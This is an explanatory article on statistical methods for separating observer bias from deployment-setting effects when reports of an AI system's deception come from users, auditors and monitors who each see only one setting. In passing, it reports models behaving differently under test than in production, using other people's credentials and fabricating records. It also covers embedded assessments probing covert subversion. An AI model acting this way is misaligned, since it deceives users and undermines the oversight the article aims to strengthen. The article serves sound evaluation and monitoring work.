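# Separating observer bias from deployment setting when each observer sees an AI system in only one setting

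## Observers, settings and reports that disagree

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is usually used in several settings at once. Members of the public talk to it in an app. Auditors test it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where its mistakes do no damage outside. The company that built it also uses it for its own work, where a second program, called a monitor, reads the logs and flags apparent misconduct. Users, auditors and the monitor all report on the same system, but their reports can disagree widely.

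Suppose users report that the system deceived them in 0.5% of sessions, while auditors testing it in a sandbox report deception in 18%. The system may deceive more often in the sandbox, in which case engineers need to find out why. Or it may behave the same way in both settings, while the auditors judge more strictly, provoke it more, or record more of what they find. In that case, the gap comes from how the auditors work and is not evidence about the system. If no observer has seen both settings, the reports alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

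An observer is anyone or anything that reports on the system, such as a user, an auditor, a human reviewer or a monitoring model. A setting is the deployment context in which the system runs. The setting effect is the difference in the system's behaviour between settings, which studies usually aim to measure. The observer effect, or observer bias, is the part of a report that comes from who made it. "Bias" does not imply bad faith here, since even a careful auditor has an observer effect.

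The setting can affect how a model behaves, sometimes in an unexpected direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares fixed tests with production (live use). Some models do a lot of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about how someone is testing or overseeing them). Those models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, although one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful for comparing models even though its rates did not match those in production. OpenAI could make this comparison because it sees both settings, unlike an outside auditor who sees only the sandbox.

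### How an observer shapes a report

Severity is how strictly an observer scores, compared with other observers scoring the same behaviour. Researchers in educational testing have long estimated it with the many-facet Rasch model, and some now apply that model to AI. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses it for human and language-model raters who score text summaries from 1 to 5:

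$$\log \frac{P(\text{score} = c+1)}{P(\text{score} = c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here θ is the quality of summary *i*, ρ is the severity of rater *r*, δ is how hard it is to score well on dimension *d* of the rating form, and τ is how hard it is to get from score *c* to the next one up. When θ, δ and τ cancel out, a rater with severity 0 is equally likely to give a summary either of two neighbouring scores. A rater with severity 1, choosing between the same two scores for the same summary, gives the higher one only about 27% of the time.

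Differences in rater severity can account for much of the variation in ratings. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models handle second-language education, raters judged whether the tasks were authentic and the scoring criteria adequate. Rater severity accounted for 27–33% of the variance in those judgements. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva, 2026) found that nine language models annotating a collection of hate speech differed systematically from human raters in how strictly they scored. Neither result comes from a safety audit, so the share of variance due to severity could be quite different in audits. But there is no obvious reason to expect auditors, users and monitoring models to be equally strict when raters using a common rating form are not.

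Elicitation is what an observer causes the system to do through their choice of questions or tests. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe gives it little occasion to misbehave. OpenAI describes auditor agents at the other extreme. These are AI programs with a large computing budget that alter a task or its environment, watch how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Ordinary use might have led to these incidents only rarely, or never.

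Even two professional auditors will elicit different behaviour. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made this point when it and OpenAI tested each other's systems. VentureBeat quotes it as saying that its simulated high-stakes scenarios are likely to reveal behaviour that would appear less often in tests with real users. It added that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", too many for one research team to explore.

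The remaining source of observer effects is selection, the choice of what to report. Users mostly write in when something has annoyed them. Professional observers select too, sometimes because a contract requires it. For example, the nonprofit research lab Transluce has agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI, with access to at least one model the company uses only internally. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab may not publish results about internal-only models. Its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee and the public will read different accounts from the same observer.

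These influences multiply, so small differences in working habits can produce a very large gap. The 0.5% and 18% rates could arise even if the software environment had no effect and the system responded identically to identical requests in both places. In an invented example that ignores false alarms, users' everyday requests lead to deception in 4% of sessions. Users regard half of those cases as deception and report a quarter of that half, which gives 0.5%. The auditors' probing requests lead to deception in 20% of sessions. The auditors regard nine in ten of those cases as deception and report them all, which gives 18%, or 36 times the users' rate.

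### What travels with the observer

Before estimating anything, the analyst has to decide which of these influences belong to the observer and which to the setting. It helps to imagine an auditor leaving the sandbox to spend a week on the public app. She would presumably take her strictness with her, while the sandbox's made-up files and simulated tools would stay behind. Her hostile prompts could belong to either her or the setting.

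If the analyst attributes the prompts to the observer, the setting is only the environment in which the system runs. The setting effect is then the difference between how the system treats the same request in the sandbox and in the app. This difference matters to someone who suspects that the model recognises tests and adjusts to them. In the invented example, the system treats the request the same way in both environments, so the setting effect is zero.

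If the analyst counts the prompts as part of the sandbox, the setting becomes something like "the system under attack", and the comparison measures how much more the system deceives under attack than in everyday use. In the same example, the rates are 20% and 4%, a difference of 16 percentage points. That number would be useful to someone planning for a wave of malicious users. Either definition is legitimate, but it is a mistake to estimate the effect under one definition and draw a conclusion that requires the other, for instance by citing the 16 points as evidence that the model can tell when it is in a test.

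An analyst can also avoid the choice by treating elicitation as a separate factor. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) takes a similar approach to the parts of a language-model rater. It varied the model, template and format separately, rather than treating each combination of them as one "rater", and it also varied the patient and the view. It collected one observation for every combination of these five factors, which allowed it to divide the variation in scores among 31 effects, one for each factor and each combination of factors. However, the number of combinations to observe grows quickly, and an auditor working by hand could not cover many of them.

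Nearly everything else about an observation also has to be assigned to either the setting or the observer. A scoring guide that a company imposes on everyone who reviews its internal tools belongs to the setting, while a reviewer's personal strictness in applying it belongs to the reviewer. Transluce's publication limit probably belongs with the internal-only models, because any assessor who signed the same terms would leave the same gap. Tools are harder to assign. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the system tested, its tool access and its evaluation harness (the software that hands the model its tasks and runs its tools) among the things that assessments increasingly need to disclose. A harness that comes with the sandbox is part of the setting, while one that an auditor brings from job to job is part of the observer, and an analyst cannot tell which was used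 without that disclosure.

### Nested, crossed and partly overlapping designs

Once the analyst has settled what counts as observer and what as setting, a grid shows who has reported on what. Here are the users and auditors from the example, with an invented figure for the monitor:

| Observer | Public app | Audit sandbox | Internal tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 0.5% | no report | no report |
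| Auditors | no report | 18% | no report |
| Monitor | no report | no report | 3% |

Statisticians call this a nested design because each observer sees only one setting. Hiring two more audit teams for the sandbox would add rows to the grid, but the design would stay nested as long as none of the teams saw the app or the internal tools.

In a crossed design, every observer reports on every setting, so all nine cells have a figure. With partial overlap, some observers report on more than one setting, but not every observer reports on every setting. If the auditors also reviewed a sample of sessions from the public app, for example, only four of the nine cells would have figures.

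Reading along a row compares settings for the same observer, and reading down a column compares observers in the same setting. No row or column in the grid above has two figures, so neither comparison is possible, and more data of this kind provably cannot separate the two effects.

A single study can be nested in one respect and crossed in another. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) analysed the writing of 30 people on two types of task, with two human raters and seven AI raters. Each writing prompt belonged to only one task type, so prompts were nested in types. The raters scored both types, so raters and types were crossed. This made it possible to check whether a rater was harsher on one type than on the other, which could not have been done with separate raters for each type.

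### The OpenAI assessments of November 2026

A current case shows how quickly real arrangements become more complicated than the grid. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, names four outside organisations that will evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems. An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access to some of its internal models and records. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the announcement at length, and it assigns the work as follows:

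| Assessor | What it examines | What it works from |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints (copies saved during training), training data, test results, flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
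| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documentation |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, for monitoring and debugging | Model internals, through Goodfire's own analysis platform |

The evaluators' terms also differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, while Transluce has six weeks. METR will set its own priorities within the chosen training run. The scope of a further METR assessment, on monitoring, is not yet settled. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some findings.

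Much of the public argument has been about whether this access is good enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

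Uneven access makes the four reports harder to compare than limited access would, because four assessors under the same tight restrictions would at least share the same gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access. An assessor who can interview staff may hear about problems that another would never think to look for, and this difference would come from the contract, regardless of the assessors' skill or strictness.

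It is also not entirely clear which settings the assessors will see. Apollo's announcement covers training, evaluations and internal deployment. But on December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If the pilot proceeds that way, Apollo's row of the grid will cover only part of one setting instead of several.

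The larger difficulty is that the four scopes partly address different questions, as well as different settings. If Apollo found no covert subversion and METR found plenty of misaligned behaviour, the models may have behaved worse in METR's training run than in the material Apollo examined, or METR may have searched harder or scored more strictly. Both could also be right about the same model, because a model that cheats openly on its training tasks is misaligned without being covert. Transluce and Goodfire each examine something else. Transluce could report that OpenAI's tests cover too little without contradicting Apollo or METR, because it is assessing the tests.

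A grid of observers by settings requires every cell to measure the same thing, which is not the case here. If Apollo's checkpoints include some from the run METR is examining, both could score the same transcripts for the same narrowly defined behaviour, which would make their figures comparable. Rotating the assessors between scopes would also help, but only after they had agreed on at least one question they would all answer.

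## Checking whether the reports can be separated at all

An analyst can find out whether a set of reports will separate the setting effect from the observer effect before anyone has read a transcript. The answer depends on who reports on which setting and on what the analyst will assume about bias. The usual starting point is to treat a report as a sum of four parts:

$$\text{report} = \text{overall level} + \text{setting effect} + \text{observer effect} + \text{noise}$$

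For observer *o* in setting *s*, this becomes

$$y_{os} = \mu + \beta_s + \gamma_o + \varepsilon_{os}$$

Here μ is the overall level, β is how far the system's behaviour in that setting departs from it, γ is the observer's bias, and ε is chance variation between transcripts. The setting effect between the sandbox and the public app is the difference between their β values. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, use nearly the same model for an AI agent that conducts job interviews, with successive batches of recordings in place of settings.

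The model is additive. γ is not indexed by setting, so an observer has the same bias in every setting. Real observers' biases may vary by setting, but assuming they don't makes separation easier. Letting bias vary adds unknowns, so a design that can't separate observer bias from setting under additivity can't do so without it either.

The units can be percentage points, as below, or log-odds, as in the many-facet Rasch model. If influences multiply, as when users recognise half of the deception and report a quarter of what they recognise, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The following argument works on any of these scales.

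### Why nested reports fit more than one account

In a new invented example, users flag 4% of public-chat transcripts as deceptive, auditors flag 12% of sandbox transcripts, and a monitor flags 7% of transcripts from the company's internal tools.

Adding any number *c* to the sandbox's β and subtracting it from the auditors' γ leaves the predicted sandbox rate unchanged, because μ + (β + *c*) + (γ − *c*) = μ + β + γ. No other prediction changes, because the auditors report only on the sandbox and nobody else reports on it. The same step works for the monitor and the internal tools. Every value of *c* fits the reports equally well, so the setting effect is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data would not narrow it down to one value.

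Here are three of the infinitely many accounts that fit, each written as the true rate of deception plus the observer's bias, in percentage points:

| Account | Users, public chat | Auditors, sandbox | Monitor, internal tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour, different observers | 4 + 0 | 4 + 8 | 4 + 3 |
| Unbiased observers, different behaviour | 4 + 0 | 12 + 0 | 7 + 0 |
| Better behaviour in the sandbox, very strict auditors | 4 + 0 | 2 + 10 | 9 − 2 |
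| Rate flagged | 4 | 12 | 7 |

The third account shows that the truth need not lie between the first two, though people tend to assume it does. The system could deceive half as often in the sandbox as in public, and the auditors would still flag three times as many transcripts as the users.

Reading more transcripts gives a more precise estimate of the gap between auditors and users but doesn't help explain it. With 1,000 transcripts from each setting, the 8-point gap has a standard error of about 1.2 points. With 100,000 from each, the standard error falls to 0.12, but all three accounts still fit the data. This is an identification problem. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes identification problems, which persist however large the sample grows, from statistical imprecision, which comes from having only a sample. He thinks identification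 problems are often the bigger difficulty.

The argument would fail if the auditors had also scored some public-chat transcripts. Subtracting *c* from their bias would then change the predicted rate for those transcripts, which the data could contradict. Zhang and Esposito's practical rule is that an evaluation programme whose raters do not overlap cannot separate the raters' bias from the agent's behaviour.

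### The same check with a matrix

The proof is easy to follow by eye for three observers, but a study with dozens needs a computer. The analyst writes one row for each kind of report and one column for each unknown, and enters a 1 wherever the unknown is part of that report's prediction. Public chat and its users are the baseline, so they get no columns. This baseline is a convention that a crossed design also needs. It makes β the difference from public chat and γ the difference from users.

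| Report | Overall level | Sandbox | Internal tools | Auditors | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users on public chat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Auditors on sandbox | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Monitor on internal tools | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sandbox and auditor columns are identical, as are the internal tools and monitor columns. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of columns in which no column is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 3, but there are 5 unknowns. Another thousand sandbox transcripts would only repeat the second row, so the rank would stay at 3. A crossed design would have 9 rows and a rank of 5.

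The matrix also shows which quantities the data can estimate. According to *Gauss-Markov Theory*, a set of lecture notes on linear models, the data can estimate a combination of unknowns only if some combination of the rows produces it. Subtracting the first row from the second gives "sandbox plus auditors", which is the 8-point gap. No combination of rows gives "sandbox" alone, because the "sandbox" and "auditors" columns are identical and so always get the same coefficient. SAS's *The Four Types of Estimable Functions* notes that when factors are confounded in this way, any significance test of one involves the others. A small p-value for "setting" in these data would therefore be equally consistent with an observer effect.

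An analyst who skips the check may get no warning. Some regression programs drop one of two identical columns and print an 8-point effect for whichever one they kept. Others use a ridge penalty, which penalizes large coefficients and guarantees a single answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSCAR* that when several answers fit the data equally well, the penalty alone determines which one is chosen.

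Their work also shows why a design shouldn't be judged by its grid alone. They study language models that compare pairs of responses from other models, and that may favour responses from their own model family. Suppose there are two families, with one judge and one candidate model from each. If the candidates are equally good and neither judge has a family bias, each judge prefers each candidate half the time. The judges would also split 50/50 if the first candidate were better by one unit of log-odds, the first judge were biased against its own family by one unit, and the second judge favoured its own by one unit. An unbiased judge would then prefer the first candidate 73% of the time. The design is crossed, since both judges have seen both candidates, but it still can't separate bias from quality because each judge's bias depends on which candidate it is judging. Adding a judge from a third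 family would distinguish the two cases.

The check is best run early. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for the Rasch program Facets, recommends running the analysis on dummy data that match the planned design. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* advises starting the real analysis when the first ratings arrive, while an organiser can still reassign raters. Once data collection is over, disconnected subsets can be compared only by making assumptions.

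### What nested reports still support

A nested design can still support comparisons within one observer and one setting. Suppose the auditors flag 12% of sandbox transcripts from the old version of a model and 9% from the new one. The overall level, the setting and the auditors' bias are the same in both figures, so they cancel in the 3-point difference between versions.

The Winsteps page illustrates the limit with two groups of students that nothing in the data connects. Student 1 is estimated to be 2.34 logits (units of log-odds) above student 2, who is in the same group, and that difference is valid. Student 1 is also estimated to be 0.54 logits above student 11, who is in the other group, but that difference is arbitrary because shifting everyone in one group up or down by the same amount would fit the data equally well.

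Comparing versions in this way requires the observer's bias to stay constant, and it often doesn't. Zhang and Esposito analysed 2,611 recordings of the interviewing agent, made between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored alone until late May, when a second joined who scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower on an index of reliability. The raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, while scores adjusted for the reviewer rose by 0.102, so hiring a stricter reviewer had made an improving agent look stagnant.

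They could make that adjustment because the two reviewers overlapped. If the second had replaced the first, they could not have distinguished the effect of changing reviewers from a decline in the agent. Even with the overlap, they had to assume that the two reviewers' standards did not drift together, since a shared drift would look like a change in the agent.

When a developer updates a monitoring model, its new scores may not be comparable with its old ones. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer judge versions. Severity differed between versions in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A comparison of two versions of a system should therefore use the same judge version for both. This is not always possible, because providers can withdraw access to a judge, as one did halfway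 through Sunkavalli's study.

The setting also has to stay the same. In the interview data, the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May, so some of the change in scores may have come from the candidates.

The direction of a change in each setting is safer to report than a comparison of the changes' sizes, which depends on how the observers are biased. Suppose that after an update the auditors' figure for deception in the sandbox falls from 12% to 9%, while the users' figure falls from 4% to 3%. If each group's bias is a fixed number of points, it cancels out, and the update appears to have reduced deception three times as much in the sandbox. If each group instead recognises and reports a fixed fraction of the deception, it fell by a quarter in both settings. Deception fell in both settings under either assumption.

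### Setting a limit on the bias

People often need an answer about the setting effect anyway, and they get one by assuming something about the observers. Even taking the raw figures at face value assumes that all observers are equally severe. *Judging Plans and Facets*, from the Rasch measurement literature, calls this a "Procrustean solution".

A weaker assumption is that the auditors' bias differs from the users' by at most some amount *B*. Since the 8-point gap is the setting effect plus the difference in bias, the setting effect must lie between 8 − *B* and 8 + *B*. If *B* is 3 points, the system's deception rate is 5 to 11 points higher in the sandbox. If *B* is 10, the range is −2 to 18, so we can't tell which setting has the higher rate. The sandbox rate must be higher if *B* is below 8, so a reader who distrusts the analyst's choice of *B* can consider whether the two groups' biases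 could plausibly differ by 8 points.

These ranges do not include sampling error. With 1,000 transcripts per setting, the gap is uncertain by about 2.4 points either way, which widens the range for *B* = 3 to roughly 2.6 to 13.4. More transcripts will reduce the sampling error but not *B*.

Sometimes an analyst knows the direction of the bias better than its size. If the analyst is sure that auditors are at least as strict as users, the setting effect is at most 8 points. Other plausible assumptions narrow the range of possible effects very little. For example, if neither group ever raises a false alarm, the flagged rates are minimums. The true rate could then be anywhere from 12% to 100% in the sandbox and from 4% to 100% in public, so the setting effect could be anywhere from −88 to 96 points.

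Defending a value for *B* is the hard part. The interview study is an encouraging example because its two main reviewers worked for the same firm and used the same scoring form. One flagged critical failures in 5.0% of recordings and the other in 2.0%, and the difference within batches was 2.2 points. However, the reviewer who flagged fewer critical failures also gave much lower scores on the reliability index. An analyst who had measured strictness on the index and applied it to the failure flag would have gotten the sign of the difference between reviewers wrong.

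Observers without shared training can differ far more. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models sort the same requests into safe, dual-use and unsafe. For requests about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, the share rated safe ranged from about 13% to 81%. Much of that spread came from the dual-use category, but the remaining share, rated unsafe, still ranged from about 1% to 29%. If auditors and users differed by as much as 28 points in either direction, the setting effect in the running example could be anything from −20 to 36. The models agreed much more about overtly violent or criminal requests, and each rated fewer than 10% of those safe. A small *B* is therefore easier to defend for blatant misconduct than for deception, where reasonable people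 may disagree about what counts.

High agreement with human scores does not justify a small *B* either, because correlation measures whether two raters rank essays alike and misses whether one of them marks every essay lower. Sunkavalli's judges all correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average severity on the same essays differed by as much as 219 points out of 1,000.

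The raters in these studies scored the same material or, in the interview study, different recordings from the same batches. None of them influenced what they were scoring, so the differences between them reflect severity, not elicitation. If the analyst counts an auditor's hostile prompts as part of the observer's effect, *B* must also cover elicitation and should probably be much larger.

Manski argues for reporting such ranges, though many researchers dislike them, because weak assumptions can win broader agreement than strong ones. He calls contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions "dueling certitudes". The term would fit a dispute in which an auditor insists that the system misbehaves in the sandbox and a developer insists that the auditor is too strict.

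### Letting priors decide

A Bayesian analysis replaces the hard limit with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data. Say the setting effect and the difference in bias each have a normal prior centred on zero, with standard deviations σ_s and σ_b, and that the two are independent. With so many transcripts that the gap is known to be 8 points, the updated (posterior) distribution of the setting effect is normal, with

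$$\text{mean} = 8 \cdot \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_b^2}, \qquad \text{SD} = \frac{\sigma_s \sigma_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_b^2}}$$

The data supply the 8, and the priors decide how to divide it:

| Prior SD, setting effect | Prior SD, difference in bias | Posterior mean, setting effect | Posterior SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

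With a prior standard deviation of 5 points for each effect, the analysis attributes 4 points to the setting and 4 to the observers. Increasing the number of transcripts per setting from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the posterior standard deviation only from 3.58 to 3.54 points.

The data show only that the setting effect and the difference in bias add up to 8. It is easy to read more into this output, because the standard deviation has dropped from 5 to 3.5 and the analysis gives an 87% probability that the system deceives more in the sandbox. But Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, showed that models like this always contain quantities about which the data are uninformative, so there is "no Bayesian free lunch". With the equal priors, one such quantity is the setting effect minus the difference in bias, which has a standard deviation of 7.1 points both before and after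 the data arrive. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes the general pattern, in which the data locate a region of possible answers and the prior alone determines how probability is distributed within it.

Two people can therefore disagree more after reading the same reports. If an auditor holds the priors in the second row of the table and a developer holds those in the third, both start with a best guess of zero for the setting effect. Their estimates are 5.5 points apart after 1,000 transcripts per setting and 5.8 points apart with unlimited transcripts. Loh and Phelan (2016) proved that such disagreement can last forever, and can grow with more data, when the data have fewer dimensions than the model.

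Making one of the priors infinitely narrow removes the uncertainty. The setting effect is exactly 8 if the difference in bias is certainly zero, and the whole gap is bias if the setting effect is certainly zero. These are the first two accounts in the earlier table of rates. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) notes that such a prior restores identification but may not suit anyone who wants robust conclusions.

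An analysis can also include priors without anyone calling them that. A ridge penalty of equal strength on the sandbox and auditor coefficients has the same effect as equal normal priors, and divides the gap equally between the two. The Winsteps help page suggests another remedy for missing combinations, which is to add a reasonable guess at the missing observation with a very small weight, such as 0.01. In the additive model, the size of the weight makes no difference. If the analyst guesses that auditors would have flagged 6% of public-chat transcripts, the estimated setting effect is 12 − 6 = 6 points at any weight above zero, because the model can match the guess without fitting any real observation worse.

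### Treating groups as equivalent on average

When each setting has several observers, an analyst may prefer to assume that the groups are about equally strict on average. This seems safer with five audit firms and five panels of users than with one firm and one panel. Facets, the program Sachdeva used to place language-model raters on a scale built from human ratings, can impose this assumption through group anchoring, which holds each group's average strictness at a value the analyst chooses but lets its members differ.

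Winsteps' *Subsets.txt* shows that the explanation for a difference in ratings can depend on which groups the analyst anchors. Two judges rate the creativity of Anne, Betty and Chris, and two other judges rate David, Edward, Fred and George. The ratings average 4.97 for the first group and 4.53 for the second. Anchoring the judges, so that both pairs are equally severe on average, makes this a difference in creativity, while anchoring the people being rated makes it a difference in the judges' leniency.

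In the running example, anchoring the observers attributes all 8 points to the setting, while anchoring the transcripts, so that the system is equally deceptive in both settings on average, attributes all 8 to the observers. The Facets documentation advises trying both and seeing which result makes more sense. Trying both is a reasonable way to show readers how much the result depends on the choice of anchor, but a weak way to make that choice, because the two versions fit equally well and "more sense" can only mean closer to what the analyst already believed. The true setting effect need not lie between the two results, since it could be negative or larger than 8. Good fit statistics do not help either, because splitting the data into unconnected groups does not affect them.

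Any argument that the groups are equivalent has to rest on how people ended up in them. Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* recommends group anchoring when the organisers assigned exam candidates to essay prompts at random. If candidates chose their own prompts, weaker ones may have picked "My day at the zoo" and stronger ones "Einstein's theory of relativity", so *Nested facet designs* says that information from outside the data is needed. It suggests, for example, having experts directly compare essays on different prompts and match those that show the same ability.

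Auditors and users are much more like the candidates who chose. People become auditors because they are good at finding faults, and companies hire them for it, so we have little reason to expect their average strictness to match the public's. Anchoring two sets of audit firms to each other would be easier to defend, particularly if the firms had been assigned to settings at random. Even then, the averages would match only roughly. If individual firms' biases vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the averages of two randomly chosen groups of five will typically differ by about 1.9 points. That difference would shrink only with more firms, not with more transcripts per firm.

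## Deciding how much overlap is needed

Priors, anchored groups and limits on bias all use assumptions in place of comparisons that nobody made. If data collection is still open, an analyst can often get the missing comparison by asking a few observers to report on a setting other than their own. A small number of these reports will identify every effect, but the estimates may still be too noisy to use.

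### Observers and settings as a graph

The observer-by-setting grid can be drawn as a graph with a point for each observer and each setting. Each filled cell becomes a line joining an observer to a setting that observer has reported on. The nested design of users, auditors and monitor gives three lines that share no points.

The graph is connected if you can get from any point to any other along the lines. Under additivity, the data identify all the differences between settings and between observers exactly when the graph is connected. *Using graphs to find the best block designs* (Bailey and Cameron, 2011) gives the same condition for experiments with fields or hospitals in place of observers and treatments in place of settings.

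To see why a connected graph is enough, suppose the auditors also score a sample of transcripts from the public app and flag 10% of them, and the monitor scores a sample from the sandbox and flags 9%:

| Observer | Public app | Audit sandbox | Internal tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 4% | no report | no report |
| Auditors | 10% | 12% | no report |
| Monitor | no report | 9% | 7% |

The auditors' bias is the same in both of their cells, so the system's deception rate is 12 − 10 = 2 points higher in the sandbox than in the public app. By the same reasoning, the monitor's two figures show that the rate is 2 points lower in the internal tools than in the sandbox. The public app and the internal tools therefore have the same rate, even though no observer has seen both. On the public app, the auditors flag 6 points more than the users, so 6 of the original 8 points between auditors and users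 came from the difference in observers and 2 from the difference in setting.

If the graph is in several pieces, the shift that kept the nested design from separating observer effects from setting effects is possible again. Adding *c* to every setting effect in one piece and subtracting *c* from every observer effect in that piece changes no prediction, because every report pairs an observer and a setting from the same piece.

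A connected graph still allows one such shift, applied to all the settings and all the observers at once. This shift does not change the differences between settings, but it leaves the actual rate of deception unidentified. If every observer's figure is 3 points too low in every setting, no amount of overlap will reveal the error.

### Finding the separate pieces

With three observers the pieces are easy to see, but a study with dozens needs a procedure. Labour economics has a simple one, in which workers correspond to observers and firms to settings. In *Computing Person and Firm Effects Using Linked Longitudinal Employer-Employee Data*, Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz (2002) start with one firm and add everyone who has worked there. They then add every other firm where any of those people has worked, and repeat both steps until there are no more workers or firms to add. These workers and firms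 form one piece. If any firms remain, the procedure starts again from one of those.

Here is an invented example with four settings and six observers:

| Setting | Observers who have reported on it |
|---|---|
| Public app | Users, review panel |
| Audit sandbox | Audit firm A, audit firm B |
| Customers' software | Audit firm B, monitor |
| Internal tools | Monitor, company staff |

The analyst starts from the sandbox and adds both audit firms. Firm B leads to the customers' software, which leads to the monitor, then the internal tools and finally the company staff. The remaining nodes, which are the public app, its users and the review panel, form a second piece.

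The public app has as many observers as any other setting, but neither the users nor the panel has worked anywhere else. We can compare the users' strictness with the panel's, but we can't compare the public app with the sandbox unless the panel scores some sandbox transcripts or one of the other observers scores some from the app.

Abowd and his co-authors also prove that when a graph of *C* settings and *O* observers is in *G* pieces, the data determine *C* + *O* − *G* independent quantities, including the overall level. In this example that is 4 + 6 − 2 = 8, one short of the 9 needed for a full solution. For the nested grid of three observers it is 6 − 3 = 3, which is the rank of the matrix in the earlier check.

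The procedure can mislead when a third factor matters. In an example from Winsteps, two judges rate eight people, four of whom perform one task and four another. The judges rate people in both groups, so the graph of judges and people is connected, but the data can't show whether the first four are less able or have the harder task. Similarly, if the same auditors covered both the sandbox and the public app but used different test prompts in each, the graph would be connected, but the setting effect would include the effect of the prompts. This is a problem unless the analyst has chosen to count the prompts as part of the setting.

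According to its documentation, Facets may also report some unusual connected designs as disconnected. When there are three or more factors, the rank of the design matrix is a safer test.

### The smallest number of extra cells

The first line in a graph joins two points, and each further line can add at most one more. Connecting *C* settings and *O* observers therefore takes at least *C* + *O* − 1 lines, or filled cells. This minimum equals the number of unknowns in the additive model, which has one overall level, *C* − 1 differences between settings and *O* − 1 differences between observers.

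Connecting three settings and three observers takes five filled cells. The nested design has three, so it needs two more. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six empty cells, and 12 of them connect the graph. The other three fail because both new cells join the same two settings. For example, if the auditors score the public app and the users score the sandbox, the grid has five filled cells, but the monitor and the internal tools are still not connected to the rest.

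A second audit team in the sandbox would still leave the design two cells short, because the team adds one unknown and one filled cell. For the same reason, more observers would not increase the number of missing cells. If 500 people have each reported on one of four settings, the graph has four pieces, and three well-chosen cells will connect them.

Observers can be linked without any two of them scoring the same transcript. Winsteps' *Subset connection demonstration* describes a "minimal effort" plan in which 32 people write three essays each and 12 raters score eight essays each. Each essay gets only one score, but the ratings are all connected because each person's three essays go to three different raters. Similarly, two observers of an AI system can score different transcripts from the same setting, as long as each gets a random sample of them. Another way to link observers is to have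 them all score a common set of anchor transcripts.

### A stricter rule from child psychiatry

Researchers in child psychiatry reached the same count by different reasoning. A mother, a teacher and the child often disagree about the child's behaviour, which they see in different places. Kraemer and colleagues (2003) sorted informants by context, such as home or elsewhere, and by perspective, such as the child's own view or someone else's. Filling every cell of a grid with *c* contexts and *p* perspectives could take *c* × *p* informants, and reliable informants are hard to find. The researchers therefore settled for a smaller set in which every pair of contexts shares a perspective and every pair of perspectives shares a context. The smallest such set has *c* + *p* − 1 informants, which is three for a two-by-two grid and five for a three-by-three grid.

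With settings as contexts and observers as perspectives, the count is again *C* + *O* − 1, but the rule requires more than connectedness. The grid above, in which the auditors cover the app and the sandbox and the monitor covers the sandbox and the internal tools, is connected and has five filled cells, but it breaks the rule because no observer has seen both the app and the internal tools. Only 9 of the 81 ways to connect a three-by-three grid with five cells satisfy the rule. In those 9, one observer covers all three settings and one setting has all three observers. Under additivity, the analyst can compare two settings through a third, so identification doesn't require the stricter rule. Following the rule does keep the routes between settings short, which helps precision.

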